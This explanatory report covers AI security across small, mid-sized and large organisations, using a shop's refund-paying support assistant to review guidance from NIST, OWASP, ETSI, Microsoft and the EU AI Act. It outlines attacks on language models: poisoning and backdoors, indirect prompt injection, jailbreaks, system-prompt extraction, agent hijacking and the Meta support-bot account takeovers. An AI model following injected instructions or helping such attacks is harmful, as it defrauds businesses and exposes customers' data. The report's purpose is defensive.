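# Security practices for AI systems in small, mid-sized and large organisations

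## What has to be secured in an AI system, and what does an organisation's size change?

AI security means stopping people from stealing, altering, misusing or disabling a system that contains an AI model. Most of it is ordinary computer security. *AI Security Overview*, a public guide from the software-security foundation OWASP, defines security in the usual way, as preventing unauthorised access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification or destruction, but counts manipulating a model's behaviour as a kind of modification. This addition matters because a language model takes instructions in plain language, so an attacker can change what it does by writing to it, without breaking into anything.

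The model is only one component of a product. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training has adjusted until the model responds usefully to text. Ordinary software around the model collects the input, fetches documents, checks who has logged in and acts on the output.

The example throughout is a customer-support assistant for an online shop. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The shop's software looks up the customer's orders and searches the help pages and returns policy for relevant passages, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. It adds these to the shop's standing instructions, the system prompt, and sends everything to a model that another company runs. The model produces either a reply for the customer or a structured request, such as to refund order 4417 in full, which the shop's software carries out. AWS's *AI Security Scoping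 Matrix*, a classification from Amazon's cloud business, uses a similar support chatbot as its standard example of an application built on a purchased model. The shop's version is an agent, a system whose model can trigger actions, because it can issue refunds. Three firms run this assistant, one with 12 people, one with 300 developers and one with 3,000 developers.

### The parts and the attacks on them

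Training data comes first in the life of a model. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines data poisoning as an attack in which someone inserts or modifies some of the examples from which the model learns. One possible result is a backdoor, a word or phrase that switches on behaviour the attacker chose. Some large public datasets are lists of web addresses, and whoever buys an expired address controls what later users of the list download. NSA, CISA and partner agencies (2025), drawing on research from 2023, estimate that buying enough addresses for effective poisoning would cost roughly $1,000 in many instances and as little as $60 in some. The shop trains no models, so it faces this risk only through its supplier. If it later adapted a model using its own past support chats, its customers would have written part of the training data.

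The weights can be stolen or tampered with. An intruder may copy the file. In model extraction, an attacker queries a model many times and uses the answers to work out how it is built or to construct an imitation. Model poisoning is tampering with the weights, which an attacker can do before the victim has the model by publishing a doctored one for others to download. NIST cites research in which backdoors from model poisoning survived both later fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and additional safety training.

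Most attacks specific to language models arrive through prompts and retrieved documents. A model receives its instructions and data as one run of text, and nothing in that text reliably marks which is which. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing text in the input that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions. In direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the text. In indirect injection, the attacker plants it in something the model will read later, such as a web page, an email or, at the shop, the gift message on an order. A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to produce what its developer has forbidden. The two overlap, but a jailbreak defeats the model's restrictions on content, while an injection may ask for something that looks innocent, such as a refund.

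Products from very large vendors have been vulnerable to indirect injection. The OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) records that Capsule Security found ways to extract sensitive company data from two platforms for building agents, Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce, through forms open to the public. Both vendors issued patches. Retrieval can also leak data without any injection. OWASP warns that the search index behind a retrieval system rarely enforces the same permissions as the files it was built from, so users may receive passages from documents they aren't allowed to open. System prompts are also a poor place to keep secrets. NIST reports that for some models, a small set of fixed queries extracted more than 60% of the prompts.

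Tools are functions the model can call, such as looking up an order, sending an email or paying a refund. In agent hijacking, an attacker's text steers the model into calling them for the attacker's benefit. The harm depends on what the tools can do, so security engineers insist on least privilege, which means giving a system or person only the access the task requires. OWASP adopts the programmer Simon Willison's test for whether an agent can leak data. A leak requires all three of the following: text that an attacker controls, access to sensitive data, and a means of sending that data out. If the agent cannot send data out, the threat of a leak stays theoretical. The test does not cover fraudulent refunds, because an attacker needs only a tool that pays refunds, not access to sensitive data.

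A 2026 case is similar to the shop's situation. In March, Meta announced an AI assistant to help Facebook and Instagram users with account problems. Tangermann (2026), in *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, describes how hackers used a VPN, a service that disguises a user's location, to appear to be in the account owner's region, and then asked the assistant to change the account's email address. According to Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, the flaw let anyone trick the chatbot into resetting the password on accounts without two-factor authentication, and the abuse went on for months before Meta fixed it. Hackers broke into more than 20,000 accounts, as Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Meta reveals over 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked and stolen*. They did not need to steal a model or poison a dataset, because the assistant was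 open to strangers and could change account details. For such designs, OWASP advises putting access control in the surrounding software and never leaving it to the model.

The last things to secure are ordinary software and accounts. An attacker who gets a developer's password, or the secret key that the shop's software uses to identify itself to the model supplier, may be able to read every conversation or issue refunds directly. Two other conventional attacks take a slightly new form. A model's output can carry a malicious script that runs in the reader's browser, and a flood of long requests can run up a large bill. OWASP notes that most of the controls an organisation needs are conventional if it does not train its own model.

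### Who controls which part

How an organisation gets its model affects which of these parts it can protect. An application builder makes a product using a model it accesses through another company's service. A model host runs or fine-tunes a model on machines it controls. A model developer trains its own large models. These categories closely follow OWASP's three delivery models.

| Part | Application builder | Model host | Model developer |
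|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The supplier controls it; the builder can ask for assurances | Controls any fine-tuning data; the original data stays with the supplier | Controls all of it |
| Weights | The supplier holds them | Holds a copy and must check where it came from | Creates, stores and releases them |
| Prompts and retrieved documents | Controls them | Controls them | Controls them in its own products |
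| Tools | Chooses them and sets their permissions | Chooses them and sets their permissions | Chooses them and sets their permissions in its own products |
| Software and accounts | Secures the application, its keys and its users' access | Also secures the servers that run the model | Also secures the systems for training |

The builder's column is shorter than the others, but it includes the parts through which attackers reached Meta's users. AWS uses a finer division of five scopes. The lowest two cover organisations that only use someone else's AI product, and the upper three cover building on a purchased model, fine-tuning one, and training one from scratch. Fine-tuning on a supplier's machines falls between the positions, since the customer supplies the data and the supplier protects the resulting model. Many products also mix positions. If the firm with 3,000 developers adds a small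 model of its own to screen incoming messages for abuse, it is an application builder for the assistant and a model host for the screening model. OWASP therefore recommends recording who is responsible for each component rather than giving the whole product one label.

The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, divides responsibility for an example incident in which a prompt injection gets past a customer chatbot's defences and exposes personal data in a connected database. The model provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility to injection and for documenting its known weaknesses. The cloud platform is responsible for isolating customers' processes from one another. The application's developer should have limited what the chatbot could reach, and the organisation that deployed it should have decided which data was suitable for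 a chatbot and prepared a response to incidents. At the 12-person shop, one person probably fills both of those last two roles.

Buying a model therefore moves some of the security work to the supplier but leaves much of it with the buyer. Customers and courts tend to hold the firm whose name is on the website responsible. CoSAI cites an airline that had to pay a customer $812.02 after a chatbot misstated the airline's bereavement fare policy. Microsoft advises organisations to start with finished AI products, to build on a hosted model only where those fall short, and to make custom models only if they have deep expertise in data science and in AI security, privacy and ethics. Microsoft has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells the finished products, but the advice agrees with the table, where each step towards owning the model adds something to secure.

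An organisation's size does not determine whether it hosts its own AI models or buys AI from suppliers. A start-up of 12 people can host an open model on a rented server, while a retailer with 3,000 developers can buy all its AI systems.

### What size changes and what it leaves alone

Here, a small organisation has fewer than 50 people, a mid-sized one has 50 to 999, and a large one has 1,000 or more. Each of the three firms falls in a different band, assuming the one with 300 developers employs fewer than 1,000 people in total.

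The most obvious difference is staff. At the 12-person firm, security is nobody's job; the developer who wrote the assistant also manages the cloud account and reads the complaints. The firm with 300 developers can employ a few security specialists, though perhaps none who knows language models well. The largest can have separate people for cloud accounts, application code and attacks on models. Larger firms also have more money, but testing the assistant takes roughly the same effort at each firm because it is the same assistant, so the cost per employee is far higher at the smallest.

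Growth also makes AI systems harder to keep track of. The 12-person firm can list its systems from memory. The largest organisations may have dozens, from different teams and suppliers. According to CoSAI, they tend to end up with separate contracts that nobody oversees as a whole, and with unapproved AI tools in the gaps between IT, the business units and the vendors. In Britain, medium-sized and large businesses are more likely than smaller ones to be adopting AI tools, according to Wired-Gov's *Government publish the cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, while almost half of all businesses say AI is not currently relevant to them.

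Large organisations probably also attract more attackers. In the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, 69% of large businesses (250 or more employees) and 65% of medium ones (50 to 249) reported a breach or attack in the previous 12 months, compared with 46% of small businesses (10 to 49) and 42% of micro businesses (under 10). These figures cover all cyber attacks, not just those on AI systems. The government also cautions that they include only what firms noticed. Firms with security staff are likely to notice more, so the true gap may be narrower. Even so, the 42% rate among micro businesses shows that being small offers little protection.

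What size does not change is the model's weakness or the reach of its tools. All three firms send their prompts to the same model, and a sentence that fools it at one may well fool it at the others. Suppose an attacker finds wording that produces an undeserved refund of £60 and runs it through 500 accounts overnight. The loss is £30,000 at any of the firms if nothing stops the payments. The largest would hardly feel it; the smallest might miss its payroll. Now compare a search tool inside a large company that reads only the staff handbook and can do nothing except show text. It belongs to a far bigger organisation and can do far less harm. (Give the same tool the salary files and faulty permissions, and the comparison changes.)

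AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* sorts agentic systems into four scopes by how much they may do and how closely people oversee them, starting with those that can change nothing on their own. OWASP asks whether the model can trigger actions, what harm those actions could cause, whether untrusted data comes in and whether the actions can send data out. An organisation can apply both sets of criteria without considering its headcount, but headcount affects who is available to act on the results.

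### The kinds of testing

In automated testing, software generates, runs and scores attacks or checks without a person writing each one. At the shop, a program might write 2,000 complaints overnight, each with a different trick, and count the resulting refunds. NIST describes a common arrangement of three models, in which one writes attacks, the target responds, and a third judges whether the attack worked so that the first can revise its next attempt.

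In manual testing, a person devises the attacks and judges the results, with or without tools. A tester might notice that the assistant complies when a customer pastes in what looks like a manager's approval, and then explore what else it will do in response to such messages. Some manual attacks are later automated. Crescendo, which starts with harmless questions and leads the model step by step towards a forbidden answer, was first carried out by hand. Its inventors then had another language model write the messages.

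Red teaming is testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would. A red team told to get money out of the shop could talk the assistant into a refund, or could ignore the assistant and trick an employee into giving up a password. Many AI companies use the term more loosely, for almost any adversarial testing of a model. A penetration test is a time-limited, authorised attempt to break in that ends in a report of the flaws found. It might last two weeks and cover an agreed list of systems. Either exercise can use people, software or both.

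A regression suite is a stored set of tests that a team reruns after each change to check whether an old flaw has returned. The shop would keep the fake manager's approval in its suite and try it again whenever somebody edits the system prompt. AI systems need regression suites more than most software does because, as OWASP points out, a new model version, a reworded instruction or an extra tool can invalidate earlier test results.

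The usual measure in this work is the attack success rate, which can mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. The two are easy to confuse. If ten scenarios are attacked 20 times each and ten of the 200 attempts succeed, the rate per attempt is 5%. The rate per scenario is 10% if all ten successes fall in one scenario, and 100% if each scenario has one success.

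## What does published guidance ask for, and does it ask less of small organisations?

Most published guidance on AI security is voluntary unless a customer writes it into a contract. The EU's AI Act is the main exception, but the cybersecurity duty most likely to affect an ordinary firm covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and it does not apply until December 2027.

### Who wrote the main documents

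The broadest guidance is NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), which covers all kinds of AI risk, including security, under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST offers it to organisations of all sizes and does not vary the requirements by size. In 2024 NIST added a secure-development profile for generative AI, which extends its existing practices for writing secure software to models and their training data. The profile divides its readers into producers of models, producers of systems built on models, and buyers.

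The UK government published a voluntary code of practice on AI cyber security in January 2025. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the European standards body ETSI built on that code in its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) and also drew on earlier guidelines from British and American cyber agencies. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any conflicting national ones, but adoption does not make it law. The standard contains 13 principles divided into 72 provisions. Forty-nine provisions use "shall", which marks a requirement, and the other 23 use only "should", which marks a recommendation.

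NSA, CISA and partner agencies wrote their 2025 sheet on AI data security mainly for defence contractors, US federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. Australia's cyber security centre, one of the partners, labels its copy as written for large organisations and government. OWASP's AI Exchange is meant for everybody, and its example readers range from a large manufacturer designing a medical device to a small travel agency with an HR chatbot. More than 170 authors maintain the Exchange, which is over 300 pages long and free to copy. It has no legal force, but its contributors supplied 70 pages to prEN 18282, the draft European standard on cybersecurity for the AI Act.

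Microsoft adapted its AI risk assessment from ISO 27001, the general international standard for managing information security. It reports a survey in which 25 of 28 organisations said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Those lacking tools included Fortune 500 companies and governments, so even large organisations were unprepared, although the sample was very small.

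The largest collection of guidance comes from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Its researchers first condensed 7,741 recommendations from 52 guidance documents into 258. *Operationalizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and Ji, 2026) then turned those into 232 steps and added more than 1,200 resources explaining how to carry them out.

| Guidance | Staffing | Testing | Size of organisation |
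|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's framework and profile | No staffing levels | Before deployment and regularly in operation | For all sizes, with one set of practices |
| UK code and ETSI standard | AI security training for staff, fitted to their roles | Required before release; independent testers recommended | ETSI sets duties by role and never mentions size |
| NSA, CISA and partner agencies | No staffing levels | Again whenever new data or user feedback enters the model | Mainly for large organisations and government |
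| OWASP | An owner for every component | Before release and after any change | Readers select the threats that apply to them |
| Microsoft | Security architects, machine-learning engineers and red-team members rate the risks together | A periodic assessment of the whole organisation | Presupposes a working security programme |
| Crichton and colleagues | 19 functional teams, each with a named senior leader | A separate stage before approval | One guide for all, which they acknowledge as a weakness |

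Staffing gets the least attention. ETSI, for example, requires all staff to keep up with AI-related threats but does not say how many people a development team needs for the rest of the work.

### Four ways to scale a requirement

Guidance can be more or less demanding depending on an organisation's headcount, the risk its system poses, its position in the supply chain, or how well established its security practices are (its maturity).

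Headcount is the easiest measure of size to check and the least informative. A firm of 12 people selling software that screens job applicants can do as much harm as a large competitor with the same product. Thresholds also create sudden jumps in a firm's obligations. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, gives this as a reason for extending relief to firms that had just outgrown the old limit and so faced rules meant for large enterprises.

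Scaling requirements by risk ties the effort to what could go wrong. ETSI partly does this by letting an organisation that runs an AI system weigh the cost of a control against its own tolerance for risk. The drawback is that someone has to assess the risk first, which takes time and knowledge.

Responsibility for a control depends on an organisation's role in the supply chain. ETSI assigns most of its provisions to developers, who create or adapt a model or system; system operators, who deploy and maintain one; and data custodians, who control the data and the permissions on it. A firm that doesn't train models therefore doesn't take on the duties of one that does. Only a developer that releases model components has to publish cryptographic hashes (short codes that reveal whether a file has changed), and whoever trained the model is responsible for documenting the origin of public training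 data. But one organisation can hold several roles. The 12-person shop built its assistant, runs it and controls the order records it reads, so it is a developer, a system operator and a data custodian. At a large company, those roles might be split among three departments.

Maturity mostly affects where an organisation should begin. Crichton and colleagues recommend a self-assessment using a published maturity model, such as those from OWASP or the research organisation MITRE, and advise less mature organisations to start with simpler applications and third-party products. This is sensible advice about what to build, but it is less helpful for a product that already exists, because attackers can target it before the organisation's practices improve. A firm with poor security practices and an assistant that pays refunds needs a refund limit on the first day. OWASP also has a separate verification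 standard with three levels of checking, which can be applied to a particular application rather than to the whole firm.

An organisation's role should determine which duties it has, and risk should determine how much effort each one gets. Maturity can then help decide which work comes first. Headcount can reasonably affect paperwork and fees, but there is little reason for it to affect how well a system must withstand attack.

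### How Microsoft's ratings set priorities

Microsoft gives the most explicit method for ranking by risk. The organisation assigns each control one of five suggested severity levels, based on what would happen to the business without it. A control is critical if, for instance, the model handles data subject to legal compliance rules, or if compromising the model could badly damage business operations or injure or kill someone. Medium covers business-facing systems that are not critical to the business, and low covers models that are not in production. The lowest level, informational, includes unclassified data from a vetted source.

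The organisation then rates each type of attack on its likelihood and its impact on the organisation. Likelihood depends on how easily an attacker can reach the model and whether attack techniques are available. Microsoft's sample table adds exploitability and covers five attacks. Evasion, in which an attacker crafts input to make the model err, gets high likelihood, medium impact and high exploitability. Data poisoning gets low likelihood, high impact and low exploitability. A team that accepted those ratings would probably work on evasion first, even though a successful poisoning would hurt it more. Microsoft gives no formula for combining the ratings and intends them only to guide decisions.

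The sample has no row for prompt injection, so the shop would have to add one. Likelihood is high because anyone can open the chat window and the techniques are public. Impact depends on the refund tool, which the shop controls. If the software refuses to pay out more than £500 in any 24 hours without a person's approval, the overnight loss described earlier falls from £30,000 to £500. The shop can then lower the impact rating, even though the model is as easy to fool as before. Microsoft allows an organisation to make this kind of substitution even for a critical control, by accepting the risk of leaving it out and putting a compensating control in its place. Limiting how many requests each account can send would also reduce the likelihood.

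The method, though risk-based, can be more demanding for small firms because it rates severity by the damage to the organisation's own business. The same £30,000 loss could make the controls on the assistant critical at the 12-person shop but only medium at the firm with 3,000 developers. The shop would also have fewer people to do the work.

Rating a system requires judgement at several points. Microsoft's criteria for both critical and high include handling sensitive personal data, so two careful teams could rate the same system differently. Microsoft suggests bringing together security architects, machine-learning engineers and members of an AI red team to fill in the table, but the 12-person shop has none of these specialists. Microsoft tells organisations with no security programme to start somewhere else.

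### One requirement in three documents

Nearly all of this guidance includes security testing before release, so testing is a fair example of how much the guidance leaves readers to work out for themselves.

ETSI requires developers to ensure that every model, application and system they release has been tested as part of a security assessment, and requires operators to test before deployment. It recommends using independent testers with relevant technical skills and checking whether outputs would let users reconstruct hidden parts of the model or gain unintended influence over the system. The standard does not specify which attacks to try, how often to try them or what result should stop a release. ETSI puts implementation examples and a method for assessing conformity into two companion documents. On the wording of the standard alone, testing within a security assessment could mean six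 weeks of work by an outside red team, or an hour in which the developer at the 12-person shop pastes fake manager's approvals into the chat and writes down what happens.

NSA, CISA and partner agencies ask for more than this, but with less explanation. They call for "comprehensive security testing" without defining "comprehensive", and for adversarial testing and formal verification (mathematical proof that software meets its specification) where these are appropriate and possible. They also want verification repeated each time new data or user feedback enters the model. This makes it clear when a firm that trains or fine-tunes models must retest. The shop does neither, so on a literal reading it would never have to retest, even after its supplier replaced the model with a new version.

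OWASP's guidance is closer to what a small team can use, because one person could do the following steps with a spreadsheet. OWASP asks an organisation to write down unacceptable outcomes before building anything, and to check before release whether the system meets its security requirements on both ordinary and hostile inputs. It also asks the team to record the test data, the threats considered, the model version, the configuration and the conditions of use with each result, and to test again after any change.

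ETSI and the agencies set no pass mark for these tests, and OWASP leaves the organisation to choose its own criteria. If the shop runs 2,000 hostile complaints through the assistant and three produce an undeserved refund, the success rate is 0.15% per attempt. An attacker with a script could then expect about one refund in every 667 attempts. A large firm can ask a specialist whether that is safe enough for release, but at the shop the developer who built the assistant will probably decide.

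### What the EU AI Act requires

*Article 15*, published online by the European Commission, sets out the Act's main cybersecurity duty. A high-risk system must resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. Where appropriate, the provider must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks. The listed attacks are data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs designed to make the model err, and attacks on confidentiality. The article does not list prompt injection, though it fits the general wording about altering a system's use or outputs.

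The Act classes two groups of AI systems as high-risk. The first is systems for uses listed in its Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and education. The second is AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. A shop's refund assistant would almost certainly fall outside both groups. Software that ranks job applicants falls within the first, whether the organisation that makes it has 12 people or 3,000. The Act also applies to providers outside the EU that place systems on the EU market, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. Separate security duties cover the most capable general-purpose models.

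The high-risk rules take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. An amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 set these later dates, but many web pages still give the old date of 2 August 2026. The European Union attributed the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

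The amendment also widened the concessions for smaller firms. EU law defines small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) as firms that have fewer than 250 employees and stay within limits on turnover or assets. The new class of small mid-caps covers firms with fewer than 750 employees and less than €150 million in turnover, according to ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know as the AI Omnibus enters* (2026). ACT, a trade association for small developers, had lobbied for several of the changes.

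| Matter | SME | Small mid-cap | Larger firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Simplified form, which assessors must accept | Simplified form, which assessors must accept | Full documentation |
| Quality management system | In proportion to size; some elements simplified if the firm has no partner or linked enterprises | In proportion to size | In proportion to size |
| Ceiling on fines | The lower of a fixed sum and a share of turnover | The lower of the two, except for prohibited uses of AI | The higher of the two |
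| Any supervised test environment run by the EU's AI Office | Priority access | Priority access | Ordinary access |
| Cybersecurity under Article 15 | Appropriate to the risks | Appropriate to the risks | Appropriate to the risks |

The maximum fine for breaching the high-risk requirements is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and small mid-caps and smaller firms face the lower of the two. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million therefore faces at most €3 million, where the older rule would have allowed €15 million. For a 12-person firm with a turnover of €2 million, the maximum is €60,000.

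The last row of the table matters most for security. The concessions reduce documentation, administration and penalties, but they do not change Article 15. The EU's provision on quality management requires providers of every size to respect "the degree of rigour and the level of protection" needed for compliance. One change spares firms from proving compliance twice. A high-risk system that also falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of products with digital elements, counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it meets the corresponding ones in that law.

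How much security is "appropriate" remains unclear. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a scholarly analysis, identifies legal challenges in Article 15 and in the parallel article on general-purpose models. The technical standards should eventually narrow the range of answers. Until they do, a small provider of a high-risk system has to work out what the word means or pay somebody else to do it.

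### Does guidance assume abundant resources?

CSET's *What do AI standards mean for small and medium enterprises* argues that most guidance reports, including CSET's own, are presented as broadly applicable but "implicitly assume that the organization implementing them has abundant resources". It warns that smaller firms may either give up the benefits of AI or adopt it without adequate protection.

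The guides bear them out. Crichton and colleagues assign their 232 steps to 19 functional teams, which is more teams than the 12-person shop has employees. The teams' leaders include a chief risk officer, a chief supply chain officer and a chief trust and safety officer. Crichton and colleagues say they tried not to assume a particular structure, and one person can hold several of these roles, but the list is of little help to someone who holds all of them. The data security sheet is also a poor fit for small firms. In it, NSA, CISA and partner agencies recommend a cryptographically signed database that records every change to the data, digital signatures that would withstand a quantum computer, and storage certified to a US federal standard. The agencies wrote mainly for defence and critical infrastructure, so they are less at fault than anyone who gives the sheet to a small firm as general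 advice.

ETSI's *A world first* (2026) presents the ETSI standard as a set of minimum requirements for everyone in the AI supply chain, and the standard has no exemption for small firms. The shop would have to list its AI assets, publish a policy for people who want to report vulnerabilities, train its staff, assess its model supplier, keep logs, analyse threats, and write and test plans for incidents and recovery. Some of these duties take less work at a small firm. The list of assets fits on a page, the reporting policy can be a paragraph and an email address, and training 12 people might take an afternoon. But analysing threats to the assistant and rehearsing a recovery take the same work at all three firms, because that work depends on the assistant and they all use the same one.

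Defenders of risk-based guidance reply that it scales by itself, because an organisation with one simple system has few threats to consider and so few controls to apply. OWASP quotes Dimitri van Zantvliet, director of cybersecurity at Dutch Railways, praising an approach that deals with real threats "without burdening engineers with irrelevant checklists". OWASP's decision tree lets the shop, which trains no models, set aside most threats to training. OWASP also points out that removing an unnecessary AI component removes all of its AI-related risks, which is something even the smallest firm can do.

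This reply holds better for the controls themselves than for the work of choosing them. Words such as "appropriate" and "proportionate" reduce what a firm must install, but somebody still has to decide what they mean for a given product. A large company pays people to make such decisions, while in a small one a developer makes them between other tasks, often for the first time. Risk-based guidance also scales with the system's risk rather than the firm's size, so a small firm with a risky system may still need extensive controls.

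Some published guidance is written for small organisations. The G7's *Toolkit for Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises (SMEs) Deploying Artificial Intelligence (AI)* covers firms down to micro-enterprises, and CSET has published a set of first steps for organisations with few resources. The general documents could help such firms considerably by ranking their requirements, without lowering any of them. The ETSI standard separates requirements from recommendations but does not rank its 49 requirements. A developer with one free afternoon cannot tell from it whether to write the vulnerability policy or cap the refunds, though for this assistant the cap should come first.

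## What do organisations of different sizes do in practice?

Large organisations do much more ordinary cybersecurity work than small ones. It is less clear whether they do more to secure their AI systems, because most surveys on that subject leave out small firms or report one figure for firms of all sizes. The research studies that recorded size also predate most products built on language models. They covered poisoned training data and stolen models, which matter less to a small shop than someone persuading its AI assistant to give them a refund.

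### Interviews at large firms and start-ups

For the earliest of these studies, Microsoft's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed staff at 28 organisations. Eighteen had more than 1,000 employees, ten were small or medium-sized businesses, and none was a start-up. At each one, the researchers spoke to a developer who built models and to whoever was responsible for security. Depending on the organisation's size, these were people in separate teams, people in the same team, or the same person.

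Only six of the 28 organisations were ready to assign staff to deal with attacks on machine learning. All six were large organisations or government bodies, so size seems to have mattered, but at least 12 of the 18 large organisations were not ready either. Five of the 28 had a working knowledge of such attacks. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer about tools, 22 said they lacked the right ones. Microsoft's risk assessment and the study's summary put this figure at 25 of 28, but the detailed results leave out three government organisations that did not answer satisfactorily. The sample probably overstates awareness, since 22 of the organisations worked in fields such as banking, healthcare and cybersecurity. Even in these fields, one security analyst called attacks on models "futuristic" and worried more about targeted phishing and malware.

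*Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) covers the start-ups that Microsoft had left out. The researchers first approached two multinationals, but both refused after internal risk assessments. They then interviewed 15 people at European start-ups, nine at companies with fewer than 50 employees and six at companies with fewer than 200. Of the 14 who filled in a questionnaire, 13 listed performance among their company's goals for AI and six listed security. Most had studied machine learning, but they often confused attacks on models with ordinary security problems, for example by moving from inputs that fool a model to cryptographic keys in a single sentence.

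Fifteen people are too few to show how common this confusion is among start-ups, but it also occurred in other organisations. Siva Kumar and colleagues met security analysts who assumed that popular machine-learning libraries were hardened against attack because large companies had published them. Some organisations that bought machine learning as a service expected the supplier to handle its security. The 12-person shop and the firm with 3,000 developers could both easily make the same mistake about their model suppliers.

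### Does size predict attacks or defences?

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) tested this statistically in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, using a survey of 139 practitioners. Of these, 22% worked in organisations with 1 to 49 employees and 32% in organisations with more than 500. Each reported whether anyone had circumvented their AI systems, how likely they thought an attack was in the next 12 months, and which protective measures their organisation had, such as documentation, fail-safe plans and incident response. The researchers counted these measures on a scale from zero to seven.

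Organisation size predicted neither exposure to attacks nor the number of defences. No other characteristic of the organisation predicted exposure, including its industry and how long it had run models in production. Organisations tended to have more defences if they had experienced a circumvention (p = 0.012), expected an attack (p = 0.013) or had run models in production for longer (p = 0.004). The p-value is the probability of seeing a relationship at least that strong if none existed.

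About 17% of participants reported a circumvention, but only five people described something that the researchers could identify as an attack on machine learning. That is far too few to show whether large organisations attract more attacks. In two of the five cases, both involving self-driving vehicles, the participants doubted that anyone had acted on purpose. In the clearest case, employees of a supply-chain partner feared that automation would replace them and stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data.

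The result on defences deserves more weight because every participant could contribute to it. But it does not show that small organisations were equally well protected, because a single page of documentation at a 12-person firm counted the same as a maintained library at a large one. The researchers chose a sample size to detect medium-sized effects, so they could have missed a small one. They recruited mainly through online communities and direct messages, which probably favoured people interested in the subject. About 35 of the participants were academics with no industry experience.

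The direction of cause is also uncertain. Firms may add defences after an attack, as the researchers suggest, but a firm that already keeps good logs will also notice more attacks. Either way, the study does not support the assumption that a large company must have more defences for its models because of its size.

### Who has a security policy?

The best figures by organisation size come from the UK government's 2025/2026 survey of 2,112 businesses, which covers ordinary cybersecurity in detail but AI security only briefly. The size bands below are the government's.

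| Practice | Micro (under 10) | Small (10–49) | Medium (50–249) | Large (250 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal cybersecurity policy | 31% | 52% | 75% | 89% |
| Staff training in the past year | 14% | 33% | 54% | 84% |
| Formal review of risks from immediate suppliers | 12% | 22% | 30% | 48% |
| External cybersecurity provider | 44% | 64% | 70% | 42% |

The first three practices become steadily more common as organisations get larger, while outsourcing is most common in the middle of the size range. The UK government suggests that large businesses rely more on their own experts and that micro businesses may be unable to afford specialists. The 12-person shop falls in the band where 64% of firms have an outside provider, but the figure does not show whether those providers know anything about language models. Among small businesses, the share with a formal policy fell from 59% to 52%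 in a year, and the share that had assessed their cybersecurity risks fell from 48% to 41%.

*My Favorite Findings from the AI Security Decisions Report* (Zeltser, 2026) describes a survey of over 300 security professionals, who most often secured AI with the general-purpose tools and processes they already had. Features built in by AI and cloud suppliers came next, followed by controls that organisations had built themselves, and then specialised AI security products. If organisations protect AI mostly with what they already have, those with little ordinary security probably have little to protect their AI with.

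Some AI tools had been adopted by 39% of medium businesses and 45% of large ones, compared with 21% of all businesses. The survey included only 155 large businesses, so chance could easily account for the gap between medium and large. Among all businesses that were using, adopting or considering AI, 24% had security practices for it, another 38% planned to introduce some within 12 months, and 31% had no such plans. Since 31% of businesses were using, adopting or considering AI, about 7% of all UK businesses had any security practices for it. The government's report gives the 24% for all sizes combined, although its accompanying data tables split most questions by size.

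Surveys of security professionals produce much higher figures. The technology publisher O'Reilly surveyed 209 of them in September 2026, and *The State of AI Security* (Loukides, 2026) presents the results. Nearly three-quarters of their organisations had rules on AI use, but fewer than half of the respondents called those rules comprehensive, according to *Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge* (Markovic, 2026). At companies with a comprehensive policy, 17% of respondents said colleagues widely put sensitive data into unapproved AI tools. The figure was 35% at companies with a basic policy and similar at companies with no policy.

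A basic policy may therefore achieve very little, but the survey cannot prove it. Companies with comprehensive rules may also have more staff to enforce them, and a security manager who wrote the policy may rate both it and its results generously. The rules also govern what employees type into chatbots, so the shop could have an excellent policy and never have tested whether a customer can trick its own assistant.

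### Who checks AI before deployment?

Security checks before deployment seem to be spreading quickly. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 64% of organisations reported a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% a year earlier. The 64% includes 40% that reviewed their tools periodically and 24% that did so once.

The World Economic Forum breaks down the results for these checks by how resilient respondents judged their own organisations to be against cyber attacks. Among those claiming high resilience, 83% assessed AI tools before deployment, compared with 39% of those that considered their resilience insufficient. The gap was wider for periodic review, at 71% against 20%. These differences are partly circular, because an organisation that reviews its AI tools has a reason to rate itself highly. Resilience is also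 a poor proxy for size, since a small firm can be better prepared than a large one.

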